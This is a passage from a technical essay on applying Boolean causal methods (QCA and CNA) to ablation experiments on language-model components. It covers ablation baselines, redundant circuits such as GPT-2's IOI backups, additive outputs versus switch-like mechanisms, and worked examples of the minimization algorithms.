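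Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. On a scale where a dose of 1 is the neuron's normal signal and 0 is the midpoint, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the normal signal. The table would record both as "ablated". Mean ablation works better for this pair if the average over the whole data set is also 2, because the dose is then 0. But on another pair, with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, replacing the 2.6 with that average gives a dose of −5.

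For a Boolean table, the best definition of "absent" seems to be the midpoint between a component's activations on two matched prompts, because it gives a dose of 0 in every case. However, this requires matched prompts for every case, and the midpoint between two normal activations may not itself be normal. There may also be no natural boundary between present and absent. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that the contributions of most of the later components it tested changed roughly linearly as the dose went from 1 to −1.

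The choice of baseline matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zero and mean ablation on tests of grammar. The two correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, where average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations often weren't close to zero. This complicates the search for redundant circuits, because the best evidence for backup components comes from GPT-2 small.

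Broad patterns tend to hold when the baseline changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when the neurons' activations were replaced with values from a contrasting input, and by 6.2 points when they were replaced with the mean. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point in both cases. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

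Whether a particular set is sufficient can depend heavily on the baseline. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, adding the edges found for only one word-frequency band to the shared core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points under resampling, 14 points under mean ablation and less than one point under zero ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the published IOI circuit scored lower under resampling than under mean ablation, and that its score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. A report of minimal sufficient sets therefore has to include the baseline, because another baseline could produce different sets.

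### Ablated networks outside their normal range

An ablated network may also enter a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every replacement value is normal by itself. For example, if the normal combinations of two activations fill a circle of radius r, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal states. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. An ablation row that combines saved values with freshly computed ones mixes states in the same way.

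Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that normal inputs never activate. A hidden pathway could preserve the behaviour after an ablation, so the formula would include an alternative that the model never uses on normal inputs. An abnormal state could also break a pathway that would otherwise have worked.

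In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions to find out how often this happens. Checking whether the replaced activation looked normal didn't help. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the successes that depended on a planted pathway. A better test was to force later neurons back into the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision remained. That test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal.

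In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 per cent for one method and task in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen searched for influential directions in the activations but deliberately excluded those that carry most of the relevant information. Ordinary ablation looks fairly safe by comparison, but these experiments changed the activations at only one layer and one position. Testing whether a small set of components is sufficient requires overwriting nearly the whole network, so the low figures may not apply to table rows that come from such tests.

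### Why observed activations make a poor table

QCA and CNA usually work with cases that a researcher has observed rather than created, but a table of observed cases would be nearly useless for finding redundancy in a neural network. An analyst could build one by running the network on thousands of prompts and recording which components were active and whether the behaviour occurred, which would avoid the problems with ablation.

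Every activation is a function of the input and the earlier layers. Suppose an early component S activates A, B, C and D whenever a name appears twice in the prompt. Only two of the sixteen configurations then occur, one with all four active and Y present, the other with all four inactive and Y absent. More prompts of the same kind would only repeat these two rows. A ↔ Y fits this table perfectly, and so does B ↔ Y. If S also activates a component E that has no effect on the output, E ↔ Y fits as well, because S is a common cause of E and Y.

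CNA needs pairs of rows that isolate each cause. For A, it needs two rows in which B is present and C\*D is absent, with A and Y both present in one row and both absent in the other. The observed table contains no such pair, while the complete ablation table contains three.

Backups are even harder to observe. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, while the network is intact, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. The two differ only after the main component is ablated. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main name movers together with their eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

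With ablation, the analyst sets the factors and can run combinations that no prompt would produce. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines a limit to this control when components feed into one another. If A feeds into B and the analyst ablates only A, B recomputes its output from a damaged input. "B intact" therefore means that B still processes whatever reaches it, though its activation may differ from normal.

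The analyst could instead clamp B to its value from a normal run, but this would hide backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the main name movers and clamped the recovered backups to their normal outputs, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply. Letting later components recompute is therefore the right choice for studying redundancy.

Kadu and colleagues also analyse an idealised case where components affect one another linearly and the output can be any polynomial of up to third degree. In this case, experiments that change one component at a time cannot detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of possible mechanisms with two components, and 71 per cent with five. Changing components jointly solves this if each takes at least four different values. An intact-or-ablated table has only two values per component, so a formula derived from it should not be extended to partial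 ablations.

### Keeping other causes constant

CNA requires causes outside the table to stay constant, a condition called *homogeneity*. Its conclusions are guaranteed to be free of error only if the data meet this condition. Baumgartner and Ambühl exempt causes that lie on a path from a factor in the table to the outcome. This exemption matters even when the network's weights and prompt are fixed, because ablating A may change a later head that has no column in the table. That head lies on a path from A to the output, so homogeneity still holds.

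Using several prompts can violate the condition. In the network that answers half its prompts through each pathway, the configuration A\*B\*c\*d produces Y on some prompts but not others. Without the factor P, these contradictory cases look like random noise. Resampling causes a similar problem if each row takes its replacement activations from a different, randomly chosen prompt, because that prompt's content becomes an unmeasured cause. Using the same replacement prompt for every row removes this variation.

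Homogeneity requires a constant background, but the formula depends on which background the analyst chooses. Suppose the table for the four-component example has no column for D. If D stays intact, the formula is A\*B + C ↔ Y. If D stays ablated, the formula is A\*B ↔ Y, and C looks irrelevant. Both tables are homogeneous, and each formula is correct for its background. If C and D both lack columns and stay intact, Y occurs in every row, so the analysis has no variation in Y to explain.

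A minimal sufficient set, in the strict sense, must work with everything else ablated, so the analyst has to ablate every component that isn't a factor in the table. In a language model, that means overwriting hundreds of components, which risks putting the model in a very abnormal state. An analyst could first search for a sparse circuit and use its parts as factors, but the search may have removed a second, redundant pathway. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that when two identical paths run in parallel, a search that rewards sparsity favors deleting one of them. The factors should therefore come from several searches, including some run after ablating the first circuit.

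### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

A finished table shows both what is enough to produce the behaviour and what is enough to stop it. In the four-component example, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}. Y is absent when at least one of A and B is ablated and at least one of C and D is ablated too, which gives

y ↔ (a + b)\*(c + d)

and, multiplied out,

y ↔ a\*c + a\*d + b\*c + b\*d

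The four terms are the example's four minimal blocking sets.

The same relation holds for any monotone behaviour. A blocking set must contain at least one member of every minimal sufficient set, because otherwise one of those sets would remain whole and produce Y. Likewise, a sufficient set must contain at least one member of every blocking set. For example, {A, B} and {C, D} each share a member with all four blocking sets, but {A, C} shares none with {B, D}, so it is not sufficient. A complete list of either kind determines the other, and hitting-set algorithms can convert between them.

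The two lists can differ greatly in length. For example, if there are three separate pathways, each with four components, there are three minimal sufficient sets but 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal blocking sets.

The usual necessity test of a circuit checks for blocking sets, and the usual sufficiency test checks for sufficient sets. Chen, Yang and colleagues reach a matching result for circuits built from logic gates. The smallest circuit that can do the task needs every input of an "and" gate but only one input of an "or" gate. These requirements are swapped for the smallest circuit whose removal stops the task.

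Each row of a complete table shows whether ablating one set of components blocks the behaviour Y and whether the remaining components are sufficient for it. In a network with components A, B, C and D, ablating A and C is the same as keeping only B and D. If Y is then absent, {A, C} blocks the behaviour and {B, D} is not sufficient for it. Researchers mostly run the rows with very few components ablated or very few intact, and leave the rows in between empty.

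The relation between sufficient sets and blocking sets fails if the behaviour is not monotone. Removing either of the two nearly separate IOI circuits reduced GPT-2 small to guessing, which may be because the behaviour is not monotone or because both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share. Restoring only those edges, with the rest of the first circuit still ablated, would help to decide between these explanations. If the behaviour did not return, it would not be monotone, and the analyst would have to test sufficient sets and blocking sets separately.

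## Turning a continuous output into yes or no

An ablation table needs a yes or no for each experiment, but a language model's output is a set of numbers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that GPT-2 small's logit gap between the correct and the wrong name on IOI is 2.57 when the model is intact and 2.29 when the three main name mover heads are ablated. The ablation experiment is a "yes" if IOI counts as present whenever the correct name is ahead, but a "no" if the gap must be at least 90 per cent of normal, which is 2.31. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the three heads look dispensable as a group.

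The choice of cut-off matters because most components of a transformer add a little to the output or take a little away, so the output can take many values. If it jumped between a high level and a low one, any cut-off in between would produce the same table.

### Answers that come from a sum

A logit is roughly a sum with one term for each component, because the residual stream is a running total of the components' outputs and the model maps that total to the logits linearly, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation.

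Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall facts in this way. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, including Italy and Spain. A third group of heads does both, and the MLP blocks also raise the logits of many countries. "Italy" gets the highest logit because all of these sources add to it, although most of them could not pick it out alone.

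If an analyst ablated the Colosseum heads and the country heads as two groups, H and K, and recorded only whether "Italy" had the highest logit (Y), the formula might well be H\*K ↔ Y. This would correctly summarize the experiments, even though each group works without the other. The "and" comes from the competition between words at the output.

### Calibration

In QCA, *calibration* means turning a measurement into set membership. Baumgartner and Ambühl describe three kinds of factor that both QCA and CNA use. A crisp factor is 0 or 1. A multi-value factor takes one of several whole numbers, which could represent "correct name far ahead", "slightly ahead" and "behind". A fuzzy factor takes any value from 0 to 1, and a case counts as a member of the set if its value is at least 0.5.

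The sociologist who introduced QCA also proposed a standard way to calculate fuzzy values. Ragin, in *Fuzzy Sets*, asks the researcher to choose three anchors: a value f for full membership, a value n for full non-membership, and a crossover point c between them. For a measurement x, the calculation is

log odds = 3 × (x − c) / (f − c) if x is above c

log odds = −3 × (c − x) / (c − n) if x is below c

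membership = e^(log odds) / (1 + e^(log odds))

This gives about 0.95 at f, 0.5 at c and 0.05 at n. In Ragin's example, the set is "developed countries" and the anchors are national incomes of $20,000, $5,000 and $2,500 per person. Turkey, at $2,980, has a membership of 0.08. For the set of "at least moderately developed" countries, Ragin lowers the anchors to $7,500, $2,500 and $1,000, and Turkey's membership rises to 0.57 because its income is now above the crossover point.

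The anchors are supposed to come from knowledge of the subject. Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, calls means and percentiles arbitrary because cases just above and just below an average are very similar. For example, households are poor because they cannot make ends meet, and an income below the median does not show that. By this standard, zero is a good crossover point for the IOI gap, since the model's preference switches from one name to the other there. Using 90 per cent of the normal gap, or half of it, is harder to defend.

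Fuzzy values can represent a continuous output, but both methods combine them by taking the minimum of two values for "and" and the maximum for "or", rather than by arithmetic. Suppose an output is the average of two components' activity. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.4, the output is 0.6, while A\*B gives 0.4 and A + B gives 0.8. No combination of minimum and maximum applied to A and B gives 0.6.

The mismatch is worse in an ablation table. Each component is either intact (1) or ablated (0), so any formula built from the components also gives 1 or 0 and can never match an output of 0.6. Baumgartner and Ambühl warn that crisp factors may have unsuitably extreme values when the software treats a table as fuzzy because of one fuzzy column.

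### What a cut-off does to a sum

Suppose a network has 12 components that each add 1 to the output, and the analyst counts the behaviour as present when the total is at least six. Any six components are then enough to produce the behaviour, but fewer than six are not. There are 924 ways to choose six components from 12, so the behaviour has 924 minimal sufficient sets. The complete formula is an "or" of 924 terms with six letters each.

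This is the largest number possible for any monotone behaviour of 12 components. Minimal sufficient sets cannot contain one another, and the largest collection that meets this condition is all the subsets of size six. So a plain sum, in which no component affects any other, has the most redundant Boolean description possible for 12 components.

The description also changes with the cut-off, although the network stays the same.

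| Components needed | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets | Do any two sufficient sets share nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 220 | 66 | yes |
| 6 | 924 | 792 | yes |
| 7 | 792 | 924 | no |
| 9 | 220 | 495 | no |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | no |

With a cut-off of six, there are 462 ways to split the components into two sufficient sets. With a cut-off of seven there are none, because two separate sets would need 14 components. The usual test for redundancy does not detect the problem either. At a cut-off of six, the behaviour continues after ablating either half alone and stops after ablating both, just as it would with two real pathways.

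The formula is still true. The network can lose any six components and reach the cut-off, which is useful to know about its robustness. But reading each of the 924 terms as a separate mechanism would be a mistake.

Computer scientists had the same problem when they first tried to extract rules from neural networks. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) considered the standard method of the time, which searched for every set of inputs strong enough to activate a unit. It produced about 300 rules for each of two problems from molecular biology, and they thought such lists tended to hide the network's structure. In a small example, they reduced four rules to the single rule "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". A rule of this form, called an *M-of-N* rule, would replace the 924 terms with "at least 6 of these 12".

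### Formulas that no sum can produce

Some yes-or-no tables do rule out a sum, and the four-component example is one of them. Suppose its components added a, b, c and d to the output, and Y occurred whenever the total reached t. Since A\*B and C\*D are sufficient,

a + b ≥ t and c + d ≥ t

A and C together are not sufficient, and neither are B and D, so

a + c < t and b + d < t

Adding the first pair of inequalities shows that a + b + c + d is at least 2t, and adding the second pair shows that it is less than 2t. These contradict each other, so no sum with a cut-off produces this table, however unequal the contributions are. The argument still holds if the output is a curved function of the sum, provided it always rises with the sum.

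This is good evidence for a Boolean mechanism when it is available, but it needs at least four factors, because every monotone formula with three or fewer can come from a sum. That includes S\*A + S\*B, the pattern that seemed most likely for language models, which appears if S adds 2, A and B add 1 each, and the cut-off is 3. A shared bottleneck with two interchangeable partners would then have the same table as a simple sum with one large term, and the two could be distinguished only by the original numbers.

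### Every subset of twelve neurons

In two studies, Yavuz built tables for groups of 12 neurons, recording how far overwriting each of a group's 4,096 subsets lowered the *margin*. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of an alternative.

In the first, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz chose 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects, with an R² of 0.99 (a perfect fit would be 1). No pair of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold.

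The same tables nevertheless contain many minimal sets. Yavuz counted between 15 and 306 per question, where a set had to produce at least half of the whole group's effect. These counts are below the maximum of 924, as expected when some neurons contribute more than others. The original plan was to require a drop of half the *margin*, but no subset reached that, so there would have been no minimal sets.

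For eight of the ten questions, some pairs of these sets shared no neurons. If all 12 effects were positive and added exactly, two sets with no shared neurons could not both exceed half the total. The pairs must therefore depend on neurons with opposing effects or on effects that are not quite additive, which is a weak basis for claiming two mechanisms.

The replacement value mattered even more than the cut-off. When Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations not with zero but with their values from other capital questions, or with their average over those questions, the margin did not change. The activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed from that average by only 0.12. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on for every question. It gave no evidence that the neurons carried information about Paris in particular, so a formula from the zero-ablation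 table would describe alternative ways of disturbing that signal.

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these chains and, for each of three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model could answer. For each chain, Yavuz overwrote the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from the first step's question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" A subset of these neurons counted as successful if it switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, which is a more meaningful cut-off than half of an effect.

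| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains flipped by the whole group | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains flipped by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped chains with separate flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

These subsets are blocking sets for the original answer, so they would not show alternative pathways to "Scar" even if the neurons interacted strongly, which they mostly did not. The effects built up smoothly as Yavuz overwrote more neurons, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models interacted noticeably. The subsets' effects were about 80 per cent of the sum of their neurons' separate effects.

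A sum with a cut-off also explains which chains had separate flipping subsets. Of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, 13 had flipping subsets with no neuron in common, compared with 4 of the 13 chains with larger margins. When the margin in favour of "Scar" is small, a few neurons are enough to flip the output, and several small groups can each do so. When the margin is large, a subset needs so many of the strong neurons to flip the output that any two such subsets overlap. Yavuz chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

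Resampling gave a different result here. Activations from an unrelated chain lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, so these neurons did respond to the question's content. Much of the original effect therefore came from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

Yavuz's selection method probably makes the neurons look more additive than a typical group. Half of each group consisted of the neurons with the strongest measured individual effects, and the other half was chosen using an estimate of single-neuron effects. This could easily have excluded neurons that matter only in combination. Additivity within these groups therefore does not show that language models lack Boolean structure, but it does show that finding many minimal sets is poor evidence of Boolean structure.

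### Telling a switch from a sum

One response is to run the analysis at many cut-offs instead of one. *ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents software that does this for QCA. As the required outcome rises, Toyoda often sees fewer sufficient combinations, each with more conditions. In the 12-component sum, the combinations also get longer with each step, but their number climbs from 12 to 924 before it falls.

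For a network, the range of cut-offs over which a formula stays the same is more informative. Suppose that in the four-component example each complete pathway adds 3 to the output and an incomplete one adds nothing. Every cut-off above 0 and up to 3 gives A\*B + C\*D, and every cut-off above 3 and up to 6 gives A\*B\*C\*D. Each formula holds over a wide range, and together they describe the mechanism well. By contrast, when the output is a sum of many small terms, a slight change in the cut-off is enough to change the formula.

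Fuzzy values help less. They have the problem with minimum and maximum, and Rutten points out that QCA's truth table is always crisp. Fuzzy values affect the calculated fit between a condition and the outcome, but the step that simplifies the table into a formula treats everything above 0.5 as true and everything below it as false.

A better safeguard is to check the original numbers for additivity before applying any cut-off. For two components, the calculation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is

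interaction = damage from ablating both − damage from ablating each one separately, added together

The interaction is zero when the two components' effects simply add. If either component can fully replace the other, ablating one does no damage and ablating both does a lot, so the interaction is positive. If both are necessary parts of a single pathway, ablating the second does no further damage once the first is gone, so the interaction is negative. The interaction between the name movers and their backups is positive, so some of the redundancy in IOI does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

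Pathways whose outputs add can be harder to detect. Suppose A and B form one pathway, C and D form another, and each complete pathway adds 3 to the output. Ablating A or C alone lowers the output by 3, and ablating both lowers it by 6, so A and C do not interact. But ablating A and B together lowers it by only 3, an interaction of −3, which shows that they belong to the same pathway. An analyst therefore has to test pairs within a suspected pathway as well as between pathways. Some structures also require ablating more than two components at once. If the output is only 1 or 0 and both pathways are intact, A and B show no interaction until the experimenter also ablates C or D.

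Testing every pair of components is impractical when a network has thousands of them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated random subsets, fitted a model that gives each component a fixed score, and tested how well the scores predicted the results of new ablations. When the researchers ablated 5 per cent of the 22,720 components in an image classifier, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.65 for the fitted scores and 0.34 for scores from single ablations. In a smaller classifier, the correlation for the fitted scores was 0.74.

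Those correlations show that additive scores are useful, but they are too low to establish that the mechanism is a sum. Fitting the best additive scores to all 16 rows of the four-component example, with Y recorded as 1 or 0, gives a correlation of 0.76, even though no sum with a cut-off can produce that table. The check also has to come before calibration, because the 12-component sum has an R² of 1 on its original output but only 0.64 after a cut-off of six, not far above the 0.57 of the four-component example.

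A Boolean description suits a table whose outputs fall into a few well-separated groups and whose original numbers show strong interactions. Rutten advises looking for gaps in the data, and a wide gap suggests a real switch and leaves little room for argument about the cut-off. A network could contain such a switch if a later component responds steeply once its input passes a certain level. When the outputs are evenly spread and the effects add, a list of each component's contribution explains more than a Boolean formula. Chen, Yang and colleagues represent such sums with their own type of gate, the ADDER, alongside "and" and "or".

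In an intermediate case, the mechanism is a sum but the behaviour is discrete. For example, a model that always outputs the word with the highest logit answers either "Scar" or "Simba". A Boolean formula is enough for someone who only wants to know which ablations preserve the answer.

The three core IOI edges may be such a case. Removing any one of them barely changed accuracy, while removing any two made it collapse. This apparent switch could come from the cut-off built into accuracy, which counts each prompt as right or wrong. The gap between the two names might shrink steadily as edges are removed, but cross zero on most prompts only when the second one goes. Measuring the average gap for each of the eight combinations of edges would show whether the edges interact or their effects add up.

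## From a table to a formula: how the two methods work

Once every ablation has a clear yes-or-no result, the four-component example becomes a table of sixteen rows, and the behaviour Y occurs in seven of them. QCA and CNA both turn this table into A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y, but they use different procedures and can produce different formulas when a table is noisy or incomplete.

### Consistency and coverage

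Both methods score a condition with two fractions. The condition X can be a single intact component, a combination of components or a whole formula. In their guide to the *cna* software, Baumgartner and Ambühl define the fractions as

consistency = (cases with both X and Y) / (cases with X)

coverage = (cases with both X and Y) / (cases with Y)

Consistency measures how close X comes to being sufficient for Y, and coverage measures how close X comes to being necessary for Y. Machine-learning researchers call these fractions precision and recall. The four-component example, with one case per row, gives these values.

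| Condition | Rows with it | Of these, rows with Y | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| A\*B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| A\*B\*C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A\*B + C\*D | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

A\*B and A\*B\*C both have a consistency of 1, so consistency alone does not show that C is superfluous. To find that out, you have to drop C and check whether the consistency stays at 1.

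A component can have a consistency well above zero even if it is irrelevant. Suppose the network has a fifth component, E, with no effect on Y. Y still occurs in 44 per cent of the rows with E intact, so E has a consistency of 0.44. If the experimenter had mostly run single ablations, Y would occur in nearly every row, and E would look almost sufficient. Newer versions of both measures adjust for such imbalances.

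### QCA merges rows

*Testing Joint Sufficiency Twice* (Damonte, 2023) describes the standard QCA procedure, which begins with a search for necessary conditions, or factors with a coverage close to 1. The four-component example has none, since each component has a coverage of 0.71. In S\*A + S\*B ↔ Y, the pattern that seemed most likely for language models, S has a coverage of 1, so this step finds the shared bottleneck before the main analysis. Damonte warns that a factor can also look necessary just because it is present in nearly every case. This is true of every component in a table made up mostly of single ablations.

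The analyst then builds a truth table, which has one row for each possible configuration, however many cases there are. If the experimenter ran all sixteen configurations on 20 similar prompts, there are 320 cases but still only sixteen rows. Each row has its own consistency, which is the share of its cases in which Y occurred, and the analyst chooses a cut-off. The usual value is 0.85, although Damonte also suggests looking for a gap in the rows' values and placing the cut-off there. With a cut-off of 0.85, a row in which Y occurred on 18 of 20 prompts is positive, and a row with 16 of 20 is negative. After this step, only these labels matter. (Configurations without enough cases get no label, and QCA has several types of solution that treat them differently.)

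The next step is the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which engineers developed to simplify electrical circuits. It finds pairs of positive rows that differ in only one factor and merges each pair by dropping that factor. For example, Y occurs with both A\*B\*C\*D and A\*B\*C\*d, so D makes no difference while A, B and C are intact, and the two rows merge into A\*B\*C. A row can be merged more than once, and the row with nothing ablated is merged four times. The seven positive rows give eight merged terms, which the algorithm then merges again.

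| Terms from the first round | Factor that drops out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A\*B\*C and A\*B\*c | C | A\*B |
| A\*B\*D and A\*B\*d | D | A\*B |
| A\*C\*D and a\*C\*D | A | C\*D |
| B\*C\*D and b\*C\*D | B | C\*D |

Merging stops here, because A\*B and C\*D involve different factors. Terms that cannot merge any further are called *prime implicants*.

A shared bottleneck works the same way. For S\*A + S\*B, the positive rows are S\*A\*B, S\*A\*b and S\*a\*B. S\*A\*B merges with each of the other two, which gives S\*A and S\*B. Damonte discusses this pattern with different letters and suggests that the shared factor may be an enabling condition, while the other two may be alternative triggers.

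The last step is to choose a smallest set of prime implicants that covers every positive row. A\*B covers the four rows in which A and B are intact, and C\*D covers the four in which C and D are intact. They share only the row with nothing ablated, so the formula needs both.

Sometimes this step removes a prime implicant, as with a\*C\*D in the lamp example, or leaves a choice between several. Neither can happen with a complete table of a monotone behaviour. The prime implicant A\*B, for example, covers the row in which only A and B are intact. Another prime implicant could cover that row only if it were A alone or B alone, but then A\*B would not be a prime implicant. The same argument applies to every other prime implicant, so each covers a row that no other covers, and the formula has to include them all.

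Merging rows in pairs becomes slow as factors are added, because each one doubles the size of the table, so current software no longer has to work this way. The *QCA* package for the programming language R offers Quine-McCluskey, an enhanced version of it, and a newer algorithm, CCubes, which is the default. R Documentation's *Minimize a truth table* states that all three return exactly the same solutions. The enhanced version compares positive rows with negative ones, according to R Documentation's *Minimization with Enhanced Quine-McCluskey Algorithm*. *Consistency Cubes* (2018), which introduced CCubes, reports that the algorithm was hundreds of times faster than the enhanced version in preliminary tests and solved the problem of running out of memory.

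### CNA builds combinations from single factors

CNA works directly on the cases, without a truth table. It starts by determining which factors could be outcomes and which could be their causes. The experimenter already knows this for an ablation table, because Y is the outcome and the ablated components are the possible causes.

The program then tests each factor value by itself. With a consistency threshold of 1, all eight fail, since an intact component has a consistency of 0.63 and an ablated one has 0.25. The program next tests the 24 possible pairs.

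| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| a complete pathway: A\*B or C\*D | 2 | 1 |
| one intact component from each pathway, such as A\*C | 4 | 0.75 |
| one intact and one ablated, from different pathways, such as A\*c | 8 | 0.5 |
| both from one pathway, at least one ablated, such as A\*b | 6 | 0.25 |
| one ablated component from each pathway, such as a\*c | 4 | 0 |

Only A\*B and C\*D pass. The program never extends a combination that has already passed, so it skips the eight triples that contain A\*B or C\*D. It tests the other 24, and all fail. Skipping guarantees that any combination that passes is minimally sufficient, because no smaller part of it has reached the consistency threshold.

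The program next looks for a formula with enough coverage. A\*B and C\*D each have a coverage of 0.57, so neither meets a coverage threshold of 1 alone. A\*B + C\*D has a coverage and consistency of 1, so it passes. It is also minimally necessary, since neither combination was enough alone. Here too, the program never extends a formula that has already passed.

With the default limit of three factor values per combination, the search for sufficient combinations takes 56 tests. An analyst who knows that the behaviour is monotone can tell the software to exclude ablated components as causes of Y. The search then needs only ten tests, four for single components and six for pairs. It doesn't need to test triples because every triple of intact components contains A\*B or C\*D. But this setting would hide any component that works against the behaviour, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers.

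If there are several outcomes, CNA also combines their formulas. Suppose the experimenter recorded whether a later component, M, was active, and found that this happened exactly when A and B were intact. One possible result is

(A\*B ↔ M)\*(M + C\*D ↔ Y)

This describes a chain from A and B through M to Y. Joining formulas can make one of them redundant. For example, three formulas together may be logically equivalent to just two of them, in which case the program removes the third. The analyst can also specify an order for the factors, so that later ones cannot cause earlier ones. In a transformer, the layers give this order.

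### Formulas that leave something out

When D stays intact and has no column in the table, the formula for the four-component network is A\*B + C ↔ Y. This formula is incomplete, but everything in it agrees with the full formula.

Baumgartner and Ambühl call such a formula a *submodel*. One formula is a submodel of another if all its causal claims are also claims of the other. These claims are that certain factor values are causes, that those joined by "and" are on the same pathway, and that those separated by "or" are on different pathways.

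| Formula for Y | Submodel of A\*B + C\*D? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A\*B + C | yes | It only leaves out D. |
| A + C | yes | A and C are causes on different pathways. |
| A + B | no | A and B are on the same pathway. |
| A\*C | no | A and C are on different pathways. |

A correct formula may be incomplete, so a factor missing from it may still matter. It is practically impossible to show from observed cases that a factor never matters, since it might have an effect in a combination nobody has observed. A complete ablation table can show that a component is irrelevant, but only for the prompts, baseline and fixed background the experimenter used.

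### Where each method applies its thresholds

| | QCA | CNA |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency threshold applies to | each row | each combination and the finished formula |
| Coverage threshold applies to | nothing | the finished formula |
| Guarantees no redundant parts | no | yes, at the chosen thresholds |
| Outcomes per analysis | usually one | one or more |

QCA's traditional algorithm works from the top down, starting with complete rows and removing factors, whereas CNA works from the bottom up. This contrast matters less than it used to. *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis* (Baumgartner and Ambühl, 2020) notes that CCubes, a newer QCA algorithm, also works from the bottom up and still produces the same standard output as the older ones. QCA can also imitate CNA when given several outcomes, according to *The Logical Minimization*, a chapter of an online textbook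 on the *QCA* package. The main remaining difference is where the thresholds apply.

Baumgartner and Ambühl illustrate this with 27 cases, three factors and a consistency threshold of 0.75. Their data follow, with the outcome renamed Y.

| Configuration | Cases | Cases with Y | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\*B\*C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A\*B\*c | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| A\*b\*C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A\*b\*c | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
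| a\*B\*C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a\*b\*c | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two rows, A\*B\*C and A\*b\*c, reach the cut-off. They differ in two factors, so QCA can't merge them and returns A\*B\*C + A\*b\*c, with a consistency of 0.83 and a coverage of 0.67. CNA tests A first. Y occurs in 15 of the 20 cases with A, which exactly meets the required consistency of 0.75, and A has a coverage of 1, so CNA returns A ↔ Y.

Baumgartner and Ambühl argue that B and C are redundant in QCA's formula. Dropping C from A\*B\*C leaves A\*B, whose consistency of 0.73 is just too low. Dropping B as well leaves A, whose consistency of 0.75 is high enough. A method that removes one factor at a time stops too early, because it is based on the assumption that a combination that fails will still fail when another factor is removed.

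The disagreement depends on rows that are close to the threshold or have very few cases. Y occurred in five of the seven cases with A\*B\*c, and one more would have made that row positive. There is only one case with A\*b\*C. An observational researcher has to accept these limits, but someone running ablations can repeat both configurations on more prompts until it is clear whether B and C matter.

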